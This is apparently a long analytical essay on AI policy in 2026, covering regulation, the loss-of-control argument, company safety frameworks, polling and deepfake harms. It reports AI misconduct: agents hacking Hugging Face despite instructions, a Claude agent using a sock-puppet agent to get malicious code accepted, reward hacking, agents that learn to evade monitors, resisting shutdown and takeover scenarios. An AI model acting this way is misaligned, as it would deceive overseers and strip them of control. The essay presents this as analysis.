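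The complaint about 50 sets of rules is reasonable, since a start-up can't easily build 50 versions of a chatbot. But pre-emption usually replaces state rules with federal ones, and there was no federal standard to replace them with. An executive order also can't repeal a state law by itself. Congress could override the states, but in July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. The administration has itself intervened in the industry by designating Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which Narayanan and Kapoor cite as a worrying example of government control over AI.

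Some Europeans fear being left behind in AI. In December 2023, days after negotiators agreed on the EU's AI Act, President Emmanuel Macron warned that Europe could end up regulating things it no longer produced or invented. France had its own AI company, Mistral, to protect. Marcel Salathé, of the Swiss university EPFL, similarly argues in Atlantico's *L'IA va-t-elle nous tuer… ou juste laisser l'Europe sur le bas-côté ?* (2026) that the real danger is that Europe will miss the AI revolution. The Act may widen the gap with the United States, but Europe was already far behind before it came into force. In 2023 private AI investment was about $67 billion in the United States and under $2 billion each in Germany and France, according to Stanford University's AI Index.

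The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* did much to spread concern about AI, still takes the danger seriously. But he fears that a frightened public could turn against the whole technology, including the parts that cure diseases. The Daily Beast's *AI Doomers Are Starting to Admit It* described an earlier version of this fear, in which the backlash could "ruin the future" through technological stagnation. In 2026 Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* warned that badly implemented pauses could do more harm than good. The machine-learning pioneer Michael I. Jordan, whom Cerf interviewed, differs from Bostrom in regarding superintelligence as science fiction. But he too worries about public alarm, which he thinks is "very, very harmful" once it dominates debate.

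### What an overreaction can cost

Germany's retreat from nuclear power is a good test of Bostrom's fear because economists have measured its cost. After a tsunami wrecked Japan's Fukushima nuclear power station in March 2011, Germany closed eight of its 17 reactors that year and set deadlines for the rest. *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out* (Jarvis, Deschênes and Jha, 2022) uses hourly power plant records to estimate how the grid would have run if the reactors had stayed open. Coal plants and imported electricity replaced most of the lost nuclear power. The phase-out cost an estimated €3 billion to €8 billion a year, mostly from deaths due to air pollution.

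The German government had focused on the more frightening risk, nuclear power, and made the larger one, coal, worse. Coal kills about 25 people for every terawatt-hour of electricity, roughly what 150,000 Europeans use in a year. Nuclear power kills about 0.03, including Chernobyl and Fukushima, according to Our World in Data. Japan's government has attributed one death at Fukushima to radiation, while more than 2,000 people died from the strains of the evacuation and its aftermath.

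This supports Bostrom's fear of an indiscriminate backlash, but it is weaker evidence about ordinary regulation. Germany switched off working reactors, whereas most AI laws require companies to test, report or explain. Safety rules, such as the requirement for a strong containment building, are part of the reason nuclear power kills so few people. These rules add to the cost of new reactors, but so have poor management and falling productivity on building sites. By 2011, engineers also had half a century of experience with reactors and could estimate how bad an accident would be, but nobody has comparable experience with AI that is more capable than people.

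Some claims about past overreactions are much too large. The Daily Beast article blames exaggerated fear of biotechnology for malnutrition that killed millions of people. In a well-known 2014 estimate, the economists Justus Wesseler and David Zilberman calculated that India had lost about 1.4 million years of healthy life over a decade because of delays to Golden Rice, a crop engineered to provide vitamin A. That is a terrible loss, equivalent to perhaps 25,000 deaths in early childhood, but it is far below the millions claimed. The poor yields of early versions of the rice also contributed to the delay, along with the opposition.

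Narayanan and Kapoor prefer the example of encryption, which scrambles messages to keep them private. In the 1990s the American government restricted exports of strong encryption and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released encryption software. Courts and later administrations rolled back the restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping. The episode shows that governments can correct a mistake, but the correction may be incomplete. In 2015 researchers found that attackers could still trick many websites into using the weak encryption that companies had built for export.

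### What AI rules have cost so far

Evidence on the cost of AI rules is thin. Critics of the AI Act often quoted a figure of €31 billion over five years, which came from a 2021 forecast by the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank that generally favours light regulation. The forecast was based on a draft of the Act, before any company had to comply with it. CEPS, the Brussels think tank whose research the forecast used, objected that it applied a worst-case cost far too widely.

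The best measurements are of the effects of an older European law, the privacy regulation GDPR, which took effect in 2018. Janssen and colleagues (2022), in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, studied 4.1 million apps in Google's app store. About a third of the apps disappeared after the law took effect, and the number of new ones fell by half. These figures don't measure what people gained in privacy, but they are good evidence that a broad rule can discourage small developers. The AI Act's duties on "high-risk" products could have a similar effect.

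This case is much harder to make against SB 53. The law covers only models that take an enormous amount of computing to train, and its heaviest duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. A company that spends billions on data centres can afford to publish a safety plan, and the maximum penalty is $1 million per violation.

Lighter rules can also delay protection for people affected by AI. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed to delay most of the AI Act's high-risk duties from August 2026 until as late as December 2027, partly to relieve businesses. Hiring software is on the high-risk list, so under the proposal a woman whose job application an algorithm marks down would wait up to 16 more months for the Act's protection.

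## The view that loss of control is the neglected risk

A 16-month delay would be bad for that job applicant, but she could still sue under ordinary discrimination law, and regulators could still enforce the AI Act later. People who regard loss of control as the neglected risk think it matters enormously that these remedies would remain. Courts, police and regulators have long experience of fraud, discrimination and unsafe products. They often act late and badly, but they can usually correct the mistake afterwards. American seat-belt laws still saved lives despite coming two decades late, but a law on loss of control might be useless if it came that late.

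Bengio, Hinton and 23 colleagues made the original case in *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, which they circulated in 2023 and published in *Science* in May 2024. They thought that present harms such as misinformation and discrimination also needed attention, and that the same safety research and oversight would often help with both kinds of risk.

Paul Christiano gave the argument its current form in the Hinton Lectures, three public talks in Toronto in November 2026. Christiano helped invent the standard method of training chatbots on people's ratings of their answers, and joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation in September. *Driverless* (Wells 2026) quotes him as warning of a "high risk" of an AI takeover within three years. He means a situation in which AI systems pursuing their own goals "call the shots" and even a president who wanted to stop them would be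 as powerless as a private citizen trying to stop the American military.

Both versions rest on four premises:

1. AI systems are becoming more capable and more autonomous.
2. Training may reward a system for scoring well rather than for doing what people want.
3. A capable system with the wrong aims may resist correction.
4. If people lose control, they may never regain it.

The evidence on capability and training is now quite good. Most of the serious dispute is about whether AI systems would resist correction, and how far they would go to avoid it.

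### More capable and more autonomous systems

In 2024 Bengio and colleagues relied mainly on trends. Each year, investment in training the leading models tripled, chips became 1.4 times more cost-effective, and training algorithms became 2.5 times more efficient. Multiplied together, these figures imply that the effective computing power behind the best models grew about tenfold a year. Autonomy was harder to show, and their main example was GPT-4, which people had quickly adapted to browse the web and to design and run chemistry experiments.

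The evidence from 2026 is more direct. Campbell (2026) reports in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* that, by Anthropic's own measure, its model Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development. In *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, Constantin (2026) reports that Christiano became more worried during the autumn, partly because systems from OpenAI and Anthropic had produced hundreds of mathematical results in about a month.

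Christiano is most concerned about what happens once AI can do all of AI research. Better algorithms would then produce better automated researchers, who would find still better algorithms. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026), he estimates that six months of this could bring more progress in algorithms than the nearly ten years since the Transformer, the design behind today's language models.

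That feedback might also stall, because each improvement could be harder to find than the last and automated researchers would still need computers to run their experiments. Christiano calls the evidence very uncertain, and his forecast for full automation ranges from several months to several years. But AI systems can become more capable and autonomous without an intelligence explosion. The feedback mainly affects how much time people would have to fix problems.

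### Training for a high score

Developers can't write down everything they want from an AI system, so they reward something measurable that usually goes along with it. The system may then learn to pursue the measurement instead. The philosopher David Thorstad, a critic of the argument, gives examples in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026). One agent earned reward for minimising the number of dry tomato plants it could see, so it put a bucket over its head. Another learned to open chests with keys, but when researchers moved it to a place full of keys, it collected the keys and ignored the chests. The first agent's reward was wrong, while the second learned the wrong goal from a reasonable reward.

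*Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning* (Baum, 2026) applies this reasoning to modern AI agents. Suppose an agent earns points for finishing a job and loses points when a monitor catches it breaking a safety rule. Breaking the rule increases its average score whenever the extra reward exceeds the penalty multiplied by the chance of detection. If a violation earns 10 extra points, the penalty is 30 and the monitor catches one violation in five, the average penalty is 6 points and the agent gains 4. The developer could fix this by raising the penalty above 50. But more training can also make the agent less safe by making it better at evading the monitor. If detection fell to one in ten, the penalty would have to exceed 100. This argument is based on an analysis of incentives, not an experiment, so it doesn't show how often real training goes wrong in this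 way.

Thorstad doubts that such errors would lead to catastrophe, because modern language models understand morality much better than the tomato agent did. He asked GPT-4o, which was far from the best model available, to imagine that it was superintelligent and that its only aim was to cure cancer as fast as possible. He then asked whether it would give every living person a tumour to speed up the research. The model refused, saying that its goal was to save lives and end suffering. Thorstad adds that no known case of an AI system learning the wrong goal comes close to the scale the argument needs, and that many of the examples involve very simple systems.

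Proponents of this view reply that a model's answers in conversation are a poor guide to what it does as an agent. Baum points out that an agent may learn to respect safety rules only in situations that resemble its safety training. Yudkowsky (2026), in *The Talker Does Not Control The Doer (in Current AIs)*, compares a friendly chatbot to Germany's ambassador in Moscow in 1941. The ambassador reassured the Soviets, probably sincerely, but he didn't control the German army and learned of the invasion only hours before it began.

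This argument convincingly answers the cancer question. OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face even though their model appeared to understand the instructions it was breaking. The argument is less convincing as a case for despair. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Evan Hubinger of Anthropic (writing as evhub, 2025) considered most current models "pretty well aligned", though he remained very worried about future ones.

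### Resistance to correction

The usual explanation for why a system with the wrong aims would fight to keep them is "instrumental convergence", the idea that money, influence and staying switched on are useful for almost any goal, so systems with very different goals may all seek them. Whether an AI system's goal is to cure cancer or to collect keys, it can't pursue that goal after someone has shut it down. Bengio and colleagues feared that a capable system might win people's trust, acquire money, influence officials and copy itself across the world's servers.

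Thorstad's main criticism is that this runs together three different claims:

- Power would help an agent achieve a wide range of goals.
- A wide range of agents would probably seek power.
- They would seek so much power that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently lose its own.

The argument for catastrophe depends on the last claim, but its defenders often argue only for the first. Money would help Thorstad achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law. Small errors in an AI system's values aren't enough to cause a catastrophe either. A system that cared slightly too much about people drinking green tea would technically be misaligned, but it wouldn't be dangerous.

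In 2021 the researcher Alexander Turner and colleagues tried to put instrumental convergence on a mathematical footing. They defined an agent's power in a situation, or state, *s* as how well it could expect to do from there, averaged over the goals it might have:

$$\text{Power}(s,\gamma)=\frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}_R\left[V^*_R(s,\gamma)-R(s)\right]$$

Here *R* is the reward the agent gets in each state, and *V\** is the most total reward it could collect starting from *s*. The number γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much weight later rewards get. Subtracting *R(s)* removes the reward for the agent's current state, and the fraction in front stops the result from growing without limit as γ approaches 1.

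Turner and colleagues proved that, under most ways of assigning rewards, states with more options give an agent at least as much power as states with fewer. In a simple case, an agent can either shut down or stay on and do one of two tasks. Shutting down ranks first in two of the six possible rankings of those three outcomes. With 99 tasks, it would rank first in 1% of the rankings.

Thorstad objects that this argument counts the goals an agent could have, not the goals that training would give it. There are many more ways to harm an old woman crossing the street than to help her, but that doesn't make a decent person likely to harm her. He also shows how fragile the counting is by imagining that engineers replace the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states where an agent can count sheep in countless ways but which it can never leave. Dreamland has more options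 than the outside world, so by the same theorem most agents would go there. If they would, engineers have an easy fix. If they would instead recognize that the ways of counting sheep hardly differ, counting options is a bad way to predict what they'll do. Even an agent that resists shutdown needn't want to disempower everybody.

These objections are strong, and defenders of the argument shouldn't treat the theorem as evidence about real systems. But Christiano's version doesn't depend on the theorem. He starts from the current practice of training agents to get as much reward as they can. For such an agent, a person who might interrupt the task or lower its score is an obstacle. Thorstad himself thinks the argument requires specific assumptions about how developers build and train AI, and Christiano's assumption about reward is one. The argument also doesn't require many kinds of agents to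 seek power, since a single very capable system might be enough.

The scale of the risk remains unproven. Field (2026) reports in *'Sock puppets'* that, in a British government safety evaluation, a Claude agent had a second agent pose as a user to persuade a software maintainer to accept malicious code. This is clearly resistance to human correction, but the agent was trying to finish one task. Christiano expects the same kind of training to cause a permanent loss of control over superintelligent systems. That is an extrapolation, which a reasonable person can doubt while accepting the evidence about today's agents.

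Developers might also make rebellion less attractive to AI systems. *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), from the research group Forethought, proposes training systems to prefer $40 for certain over an even chance of $100, although the gamble is worth $50 on average. A misaligned system with that preference might accept a modest payment instead of risking a revolt that would probably fail. This would add useful protection, but developers would have to instil the preference through training, the same process that left the system misaligned.

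### Why people might not regain control

Christiano told a Toronto audience that a capable AI system could make itself hard to stop by recruiting human allies and spreading confusion, as Gibbs (2026) reported in *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*. If a government tried to shut the system down, ordinary citizens might not know whether the AI was the problem or the government was abusing its power. Bengio and colleagues note that computer worms, which are far simpler than such a system, have long been able to spread and avoid detection.

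People could also lose control without any rebellion by AI systems. A bank that has staff check every AI decision will be slower and more expensive than a rival that doesn't, and armies face similar pressure. Bengio and colleagues expected this competition to push organisations into cutting human checks until AI systems ran much of society. In an earlier essay, *What failure looks like*, Christiano called a version of this "going out with a whimper", in which people would gradually lose the ability to influence their society's direction even though no single decision looked disastrous.

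Thorstad's criticisms mostly don't apply to this slower route, because it doesn't require an AI system to seek power. But it would also give institutions more time to notice and respond, which weakens the claim that failure would be irreversible.

Critics often complain that nobody can test the takeover scenario. No takeover has ever happened, and nobody could safely stage one. AI systems can also sometimes tell when researchers are testing them. Someone already convinced of the danger can therefore treat bad behaviour in a test as proof and good behaviour as concealment, which weakens the theory because no result could count against it.

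Researchers can still test parts of this view. They can measure how much AI research AI systems do, how often agents break rules when a monitor is weak, and whether they interfere with attempts to stop them. If models did these things less often as they became more capable, including in ordinary use, the case for worrying would weaken. Bengio and colleagues also wanted developers to carry the burden of proof. Each developer would have to publish a "safety case", a structured argument with falsifiable claims that its system would stay within set limits, as companies already do in aviation.

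The claim that failure would be permanent is much harder to test. Governments plan to prevent a full nuclear war even though nobody has tested what one would do, but they understand warheads far better than anyone understands superintelligence.

Company secrecy makes even the testable parts hard for outsiders to check. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is one of the most detailed outside studies of a frontier developer. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. Researchers at both organisations were also quite unsure how to interpret what they had seen.

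### What "neglected" means

In this argument, "neglected" means that people spend little on reducing the risk of loss of control, even though many now talk about it. Spending is low compared both with how bad the outcome could be and with what people spend on making AI more capable. Bengio and colleagues estimated that only 1% to 3% of AI publications were about safety. They asked large technology companies and public funders to devote at least a third of their AI research budgets to safety and ethical use.

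Anthropic has since published a more direct figure, that safety work took about 6% of the computing power it used for AI research and development between 13 and 20 July 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). That is less than a fifth of the share Bengio and colleagues wanted. The figure covers one company for one week, and it understates safety work that needs people more than computers, such as reading through what an agent did. Outside the companies, the amount funders expected to give to AI safety in 2026 is less than 3% of what private investors put into American AI in 2023.

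Competition helps explain the gap. *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox* (Mills, 2026) cites industry insiders who say the race for supremacy might be impossible to reconcile with safety. A company that moves computers from its products to safety research bears the whole loss itself but shares the benefits of the research with its rivals.

More safety research might help a lot, at least in theory. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a company that divides its computing power among capability research, safety research and customers. In the model, shifting computing power from customers to safety research early on reduces a 75% chance of catastrophe at full speed to 51%, and a 25% chance to 14%. In both cases, this worked almost as well as the best rule tested that also cut capability research.

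These starting probabilities are assumptions, and so is the idea that more computing power produces useful safety knowledge. Christiano thinks no single current approach has better than even odds of keeping superintelligence under control (Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*). So money alone may not be enough, which is partly why he also wants developers to slow down.

The claim that loss of control is neglected is weaker in politics than it was in 2023. Hashim and Irwin (2026) reported in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* that campaign groups favouring AI safety had become a major source of money in American elections by October 2026. Leading the Future, which had started with more than $100 million to discourage AI regulation, reported no new donations in the previous quarter. This political shift hadn't yet produced much law, and the count by Hung and colleagues shows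 that federal measures specifically on loss of control were still rare in January 2026.

Much AI safety funding depends on the value of AI companies, so a crash in that value could cut safety budgets sharply. But Chen (2026) suggests in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking* that the money might matter less after a crash, because development would probably slow down too.

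## What researchers, companies and the public foresaw and did

Some of the people who worry about loss of control also foresaw nearer-term dangers. In February 2018, 26 researchers published *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2018), an early forecast of how criminals, terrorists and governments would misuse AI. It considered only technology that already existed or seemed plausible within five years. The lead author, Miles Brundage, later headed policy research at OpenAI, and another author, Dario Amodei, now runs Anthropic. At the time, the researchers knew of no publicly documented attack that had used AI. In a survey at Black Hat, a security conference, 62% of respondents expected such attacks within a year.

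### How the 2018 predictions turned out

The forecast was based on how much labour an attack takes. A fraudster could send the same crude email to a million people and fool very few, or spend hours studying one victim and write a message that seemed to come from a friend. Tailored messages work much better but take skilled work. If AI did the research and writing, the fraudster could send everyone a tailored message, even in a language they didn't speak. Brundage and colleagues applied similar reasoning to governments that held data on most of their citizens but couldn't afford enough officers to go through it.

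| Prediction in 2018 | Verdict by late 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Criminals run tailored scams at scale and imitate voices | Borne out | Criminals use AI for scams, fraud and blackmail |
| AI finds software flaws and automates hacking | Borne out | Criminal groups and state-linked hackers use AI in their operations |
| Governments use AI for cheaper mass surveillance | Borne out | Police in Xinjiang, China, used software that flagged people for investigation |
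| Fake videos of political leaders deceive the public | Partly borne out | A 2022 fake showed Ukraine's president telling troops to surrender, but Ukrainians quickly exposed it |
| Personalised propaganda sways voters | Partly borne out | AI persuades people well in experiments, but its documented use for manipulation is not yet widespread |
| Attackers exploit weaknesses in AI systems | Partly borne out | Attackers hide instructions in emails and web pages that AI agents read, while doctored images have mattered much less |
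| Terrorists attack with autonomous drones and robots | Partly borne out | Armies use drones that can steer themselves to a target, but terrorists mostly still fly theirs by hand |
| Attackers make driverless cars crash | Wrong so far | Researchers have fooled cars' vision systems, but no publicly known crash came from such an attack |

The verdicts on scams and hacking are the best supported. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an AI agent in one competition found 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software. Brundage and colleagues suggested that a chatbot might eventually pose as another person on a video call. In 2024 an employee of the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong transferred about $25 million after a video call with faked colleagues. But the *Safety Report* had little systematic data on how common such crimes are, so it is harder to confirm that attacks have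 multiplied, as Brundage and colleagues also predicted, than that they happen.

The timing was less accurate. The five-year forecast period began in February 2018 and ended a few months after ChatGPT came out, and much of the harm in the table came later. Insurance Journal's *Experts Warn on Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) described the forecast as covering the next decade, which would give the drone prediction until 2028. Some predictions were also fairly easy to make. For example, the Chinese government was already exploring ways to combine citizens' data into a "social credit score".

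The most serious mistake Brundage and colleagues made was to underestimate sexual deepfakes. They gave them one paragraph, prompted by Reddit users who had started swapping faces into pornographic videos as the report was being finished. They treated the videos as an early sign that people would stop trusting what they saw, thought a crackdown by websites had probably slowed the spread, and barely discussed the harm to the women whose faces appeared. Intimate images made without consent are now among the best-documented misuses of AI. Most of the group came from AI research, security and the study of catastrophic risks, and they looked hardest for attacks on computers, public places and elections. They did recommend bringing a wider range of people into the discussion.

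The 2018 forecast also left out job losses as outside its scope, although it called such indirect threats "real, important, and urgent". It recommended that policymakers work closely with technical researchers and that researchers think about misuse before choosing projects. The warning was excellent and this advice was sensible, but the forecast offered few specific measures and almost nothing a legislator could vote on.

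### GPT-2 and the value of caution

Brundage and colleagues asked whether AI researchers should sometimes delay publication, as security researchers do when they keep a software flaw quiet until the developer has fixed it. OpenAI soon tried this. In February 2019 it announced GPT-2, a language model that could write several coherent paragraphs before drifting into gibberish, but it withheld the full version for fear of misuse and gave some journalists a demonstration instead. Many academics thought OpenAI had exaggerated the danger, and some suspected a publicity stunt. OpenAI released progressively larger versions over the next nine months and published the full model in November, having seen no strong evidence of misuse.

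People were still arguing about this six years later. In a 2025 account of its approach to safety, OpenAI described its handling of GPT-2 as "outsized caution". The company said it had been cautious because it believed human-level AI would arrive in a sudden leap, so developers had to practise for that moment on weaker systems. It now expected gradual progress, and preferred to release models, watch how people used them and improve the safeguards.

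Brundage, who had helped plan the GPT-2 release and had since left the company, accused OpenAI of rewriting history. He said that none of the caution over GPT-2 had depended on expecting a leap (Nolan, 2025, *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history*). OpenAI had released the model in steps and shared lessons at each one, the same gradual method it now recommended. He feared that the new account would put the burden of proof on anyone who urged caution, and that OpenAI would keep releasing models unless somebody had overwhelming evidence of imminent danger.

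Brundage's argument is stronger, even though he was defending his own work. A precaution can be reasonable even if the harm it guards against never happens, so nine months without misuse doesn't show that the staged release was a mistake. It also doesn't show that the staged release prevented any harm, because GPT-2 may have been too weak to do much damage.

The delay also cost little, since few people outside research needed the model. Holding back a leading model today would cost its developer far more revenue, and a downloadable model might catch up within a few months. Robert Trager, who co-directs an AI governance centre at Oxford, pointed out that the gradual method works best when a company releases models often and each differs only slightly from the last. He doubted that this would remain true.

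### Why some far-sighted people looked past near-term harms

According to the interviewer's notes in Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Dr. Nick Bostrom, May 4, 2015* (2015), Bostrom wanted philanthropists to favour problems that nobody would have to face until AI matched or surpassed people, even if those problems were unlikely to exist. He expected that research with near-term relevance would "likely be funded in any case", whereas these more peculiar problems were more likely to be neglected, so farsighted money would make the most difference there.

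This argument is about how much one more dollar or researcher would add. Bostrom illustrated it by imagining 100 talented people joining AI safety research and 100 more joining AI development. He thought the overall effect would clearly be good, even if faster development was dangerous, because the safety field was so small that 100 people would transform it. Someone who reasons this way can take job losses seriously and still write very little about them. A writer who interviewed Bostrom in 2014 later noted in the newsletter *Nothing But a Good Time* that *Superintelligence* contained very little about short-term job losses. The experts Bostrom had surveyed for the book thought human-level AI could well arrive within 50 or 60 years.

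His expectation about funding was only partly correct. Businesses paid for near-term work that protected their own revenue, such as spam filters and fraud detection. They had little financial reason to prevent harms that didn't affect their revenue, such as a schoolboy making a fake nude picture of a classmate. Three years after the interview, Brundage and colleagues still thought that malicious uses of AI had received too little attention.

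Foundations now give far more to AI safety than to work on present harms, which is almost the opposite of what Bostrom had feared. Donors may have followed advice like his. That advice was good in 2015, when hardly anyone funded AI safety, but the argument that the field is neglected weakens as its funding grows. The advice was also about research, whereas many victims of near-term harms mainly needed police officers, content moderators and laws.

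Bill Gates, the co-founder of Microsoft, became alarmed much later and for different reasons. In 2015 he wrote on Reddit that superintelligence worried him, but that machines taking over many jobs before it arrived should be good if people managed it well. He had been optimistic about AI until recently, but by September 2026 jobs were among his main worries. In a Reuters interview published by The Straits Times as *Governments worldwide are way behind on AI, says Bill Gates* (2026), he also warned of attacks and of addiction to AI companions, and thought no government was ready.

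Unlike Brundage, Gates had already seen some of these harms when he warned about them. His change of mind suggests that visible harm can persuade people whom forecasts did not, but it had less effect on his spending. At the same time, his foundation announced that it would spend at least $1 billion over two years on access to AI in health, education and farming. That could help many poor people, but it isn't a plan to protect workers or lonely teenagers.

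### What companies prepared

AI companies prepared mostly for catastrophic misuse and loss of control. Their main tool is the safety framework, a document that lists dangerous abilities a model might acquire and what the company will do about each one. A capability threshold is the level of ability at which stricter safeguards apply. For example, a company might promise extra protection once a model could substantially help someone with a basic science degree make a biological weapon. Anthropic published its framework in September 2023, and OpenAI followed that December. The companies that made commitments at the Seoul summit promised to publish their own frameworks.

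Anthropic kept a commitment of this kind in May 2025, when it launched Claude Opus 4. It could not rule out that the model had crossed the threshold for help with chemical and biological weapons, so it switched on the stricter safeguards in its framework, including filters that block answers about such weapons and better protection against theft of the model's weights. Anthropic did this without proof that the model was dangerous, which is how a precautionary rule should work. But the safeguards allowed the launch to go ahead, and a promise that required a company to cancel a profitable product would be much harder to keep.

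OpenAI did worse with a promise about resources. In July 2023 it pledged 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, over four years, to a new team working on how to control superintelligence. According to Nolan, about half a dozen anonymous sources familiar with the team told Fortune in May 2024 that it had never received that share. Both of its leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left the company that year, and Leike complained publicly that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI then dissolved the team with three years of the pledge left to run, so the team could no longer receive the computing power it had been promised.

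METR and government institutes test some models, but company secrecy makes promises like these hard for outsiders to check. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes that independent auditors examine a company's safety and security practices as well as its models, an approach based partly on financial audits. The audits would cover any risk directly attributable to what the company did or failed to do, including cyberattacks, weapons, fraud and sexual images made without consent. Company frameworks have mostly set thresholds for catastrophes and left fraud and fake sexual images to ordinary usage rules, so audits this broad would fill a gap.

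### What people told pollsters

The public worries about both near-term and long-term AI risks. The polling centre AP-NORC surveyed 2,140 American adults from 24 to 28 September 2026, with a margin of error of 2.9 percentage points. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64% thought AI was developing too fast and 8% too slowly. Another 27% chose "about right", according to *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026). About eight in ten thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same about protecting workers.

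Other polls had similar results on the pace of AI. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), a February survey of 5,119 adults, found that 63% thought AI was moving "too quickly", and a May poll by YouGov (2026) put the figure at 71%. The size of the party gap is less clear. AP-NORC found Democrats 22 points more likely than Republicans to think AI was moving too fast, while a YouGov poll a few weeks after the May one found a gap of only five points.

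Americans' concern about AI rose sharply between December 2022 and August 2023. Since 2021, Pew Research Center (2026) has asked Americans whether "the increased use of artificial intelligence (AI) in daily life" makes them feel more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both. The share who were more concerned than excited was 37% in November 2021 and 38% in December 2022, then 52% by August 2023. It has stayed between 50% and 52% since, including in the latest survey of 3,488 adults in June 2026.

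The jump came in the months after ChatGPT's release, when people first encountered the technology and heard experts argue about extinction. The figure hardly changed over the next three years, even though models became much more capable. This is evidence against Matthew Barnett's expectation that fear would rise with capability, though the June survey came before the alarm of that autumn. Worry extends beyond America. *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth* (Lippert, 2026) reports that in a survey of 37 countries, more people expected AI to destroy jobs than to create them.

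These polls are weaker evidence about what people would give up. Respondents can tell a pollster that human control is very important without giving up anything, and about half of the AP-NORC sample also gave high importance to promoting innovation. Many people also don't know whom to ask for help. Some 39% trusted neither party to handle AI well, and 67% of Gottfried and colleagues' respondents had little or no confidence that the government could regulate it effectively, up from 62% in 2024.

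### What people did

Many of the same people kept using AI. The share of American adults who use chatbots rose from 33% in 2024 to 49% in February 2026, according to Gottfried and colleagues, who changed the question slightly between the two surveys. Daily use at work rose from 15% to 23% between April and November 2025, according to NORC's *AI Adoption Report* (2026). Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) also found that use was rising while opinions of AI grew more negative.

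People who tell pollsters they want AI regulated but keep using it aren't necessarily hypocrites. An accountant who gives up ChatGPT falls behind her colleagues and does nothing measurable to slow AI development. She might reasonably keep using it until a rule binds everyone. But companies have therefore felt little pressure from their customers.

People have acted more forcefully against data centres, the warehouses of computers that run AI. Data Center Watch, a project that tracks local opposition, counted $64 billion of American projects that opponents had helped to block or delay between May 2024 and March 2025. Ortutay and Sanders reported that data centres had become a prominent issue in major election races by the autumn of 2026.

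Much of this opposition is about household costs. In a Politico poll described in RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence*, 37% of respondents would support a new data centre in their area and 28% would oppose it. Support fell to 23% if the centre added $5 a month to their energy bill, and to 12% if it added $50. Asked for their biggest concern, 29% chose higher electricity costs and 21% job losses.

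Electricity bills are a legitimate concern, but people who object to them aren't voting on AI safety. A company could satisfy them by paying for its own power station and still train the same model. Protests about safety seem to have been much smaller. A photograph published with Ortutay and Sanders' article shows a small group with signs outside New York's City Hall on 5 October 2026, before a council hearing on AI safety.

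Data centres are also an easier target, because a building needs land, water and usually a permit from local officials whom residents can vote out. In August 2025 the city council of Tucson, Arizona, unanimously rejected a plan to annex land for a huge data centre after residents packed public meetings to object to the water and power it would use. The developer then changed the cooling system to use less water and pursued the project without the city.

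## How governments met deepfakes, fraud and harm from chatbots

The developer in Tucson had to ask the city for something, but nobody needs a permit to make a fake nude picture of a classmate, clone a stranger's voice or offer teenagers a chatbot designed to act as a boyfriend. Governments can mostly act on these harms only by making general rules and then enforcing them. These three harms are a fair place to apply the four tests of adequacy because the victims are individual people whose injuries are easier to document than most effects of AI.

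The table covers the United States, except for the first warning about chatbots, which came from Italy. Each figure in brackets is the number of months since the previous date in the row.

| Harm | First serious warning | First widespread harm | First binding rule | First enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual deepfakes | December 2017 | September 2023 (69) | May 2025 (20) | April 2026 (11) |
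| Fraud and impersonation with cloned voices | February 2018 | March 2023 (61) | February 2024 (11) | August 2024 (6) |
| Chatbots and minors | February 2023 | October 2024 (20) | January 2026 (15) | January 2026 (0) |

Some of these dates are debatable. The first warning about sexual deepfakes is an article by the journalist Samantha Cole about a Reddit user who pasted actresses' faces into pornography. September 2023 is when the research firm Graphika counted 24 million visitors to "undressing" websites. But by July 2020 a bot on the messaging app Telegram had produced fake nudes of more than 100,000 women, and counting from then makes the wait for a federal rule 58 months instead of 20. Virginia had made sharing such images a crime in 2019, so some women had protection much earlier than others. The date for harm from chatbots is the weakest, because it marks the first lawsuit over a child's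 death rather than a count of children harmed.

Legislators had at least five years' warning about deepfakes and cloned voices before the harm became widespread, but made little use of it. Once the harm was widespread, a binding rule took another 11 to 20 months. That is quick compared with American seat-belt laws, but AI tools improve much faster than cars did.

### Sexual deepfakes

A "nudify" tool turns a photograph of a clothed person into a fake nude. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue's *Mapping the 'Nudify' Tools Ecosystem* (2026) found 181 websites offering this, with more than 40 million combined monthly visitors and prices as low as $1 an image. Fortune (2023) described an advertisement suggesting that customers send the fake nude to the person in it. In a survey by the child-protection group Thorn, 6% of Americans aged 13 to 17 said they had been targets of deepfake nudes, according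 to the Online News Association's *Exposing the scourge of AI nudifiers*.

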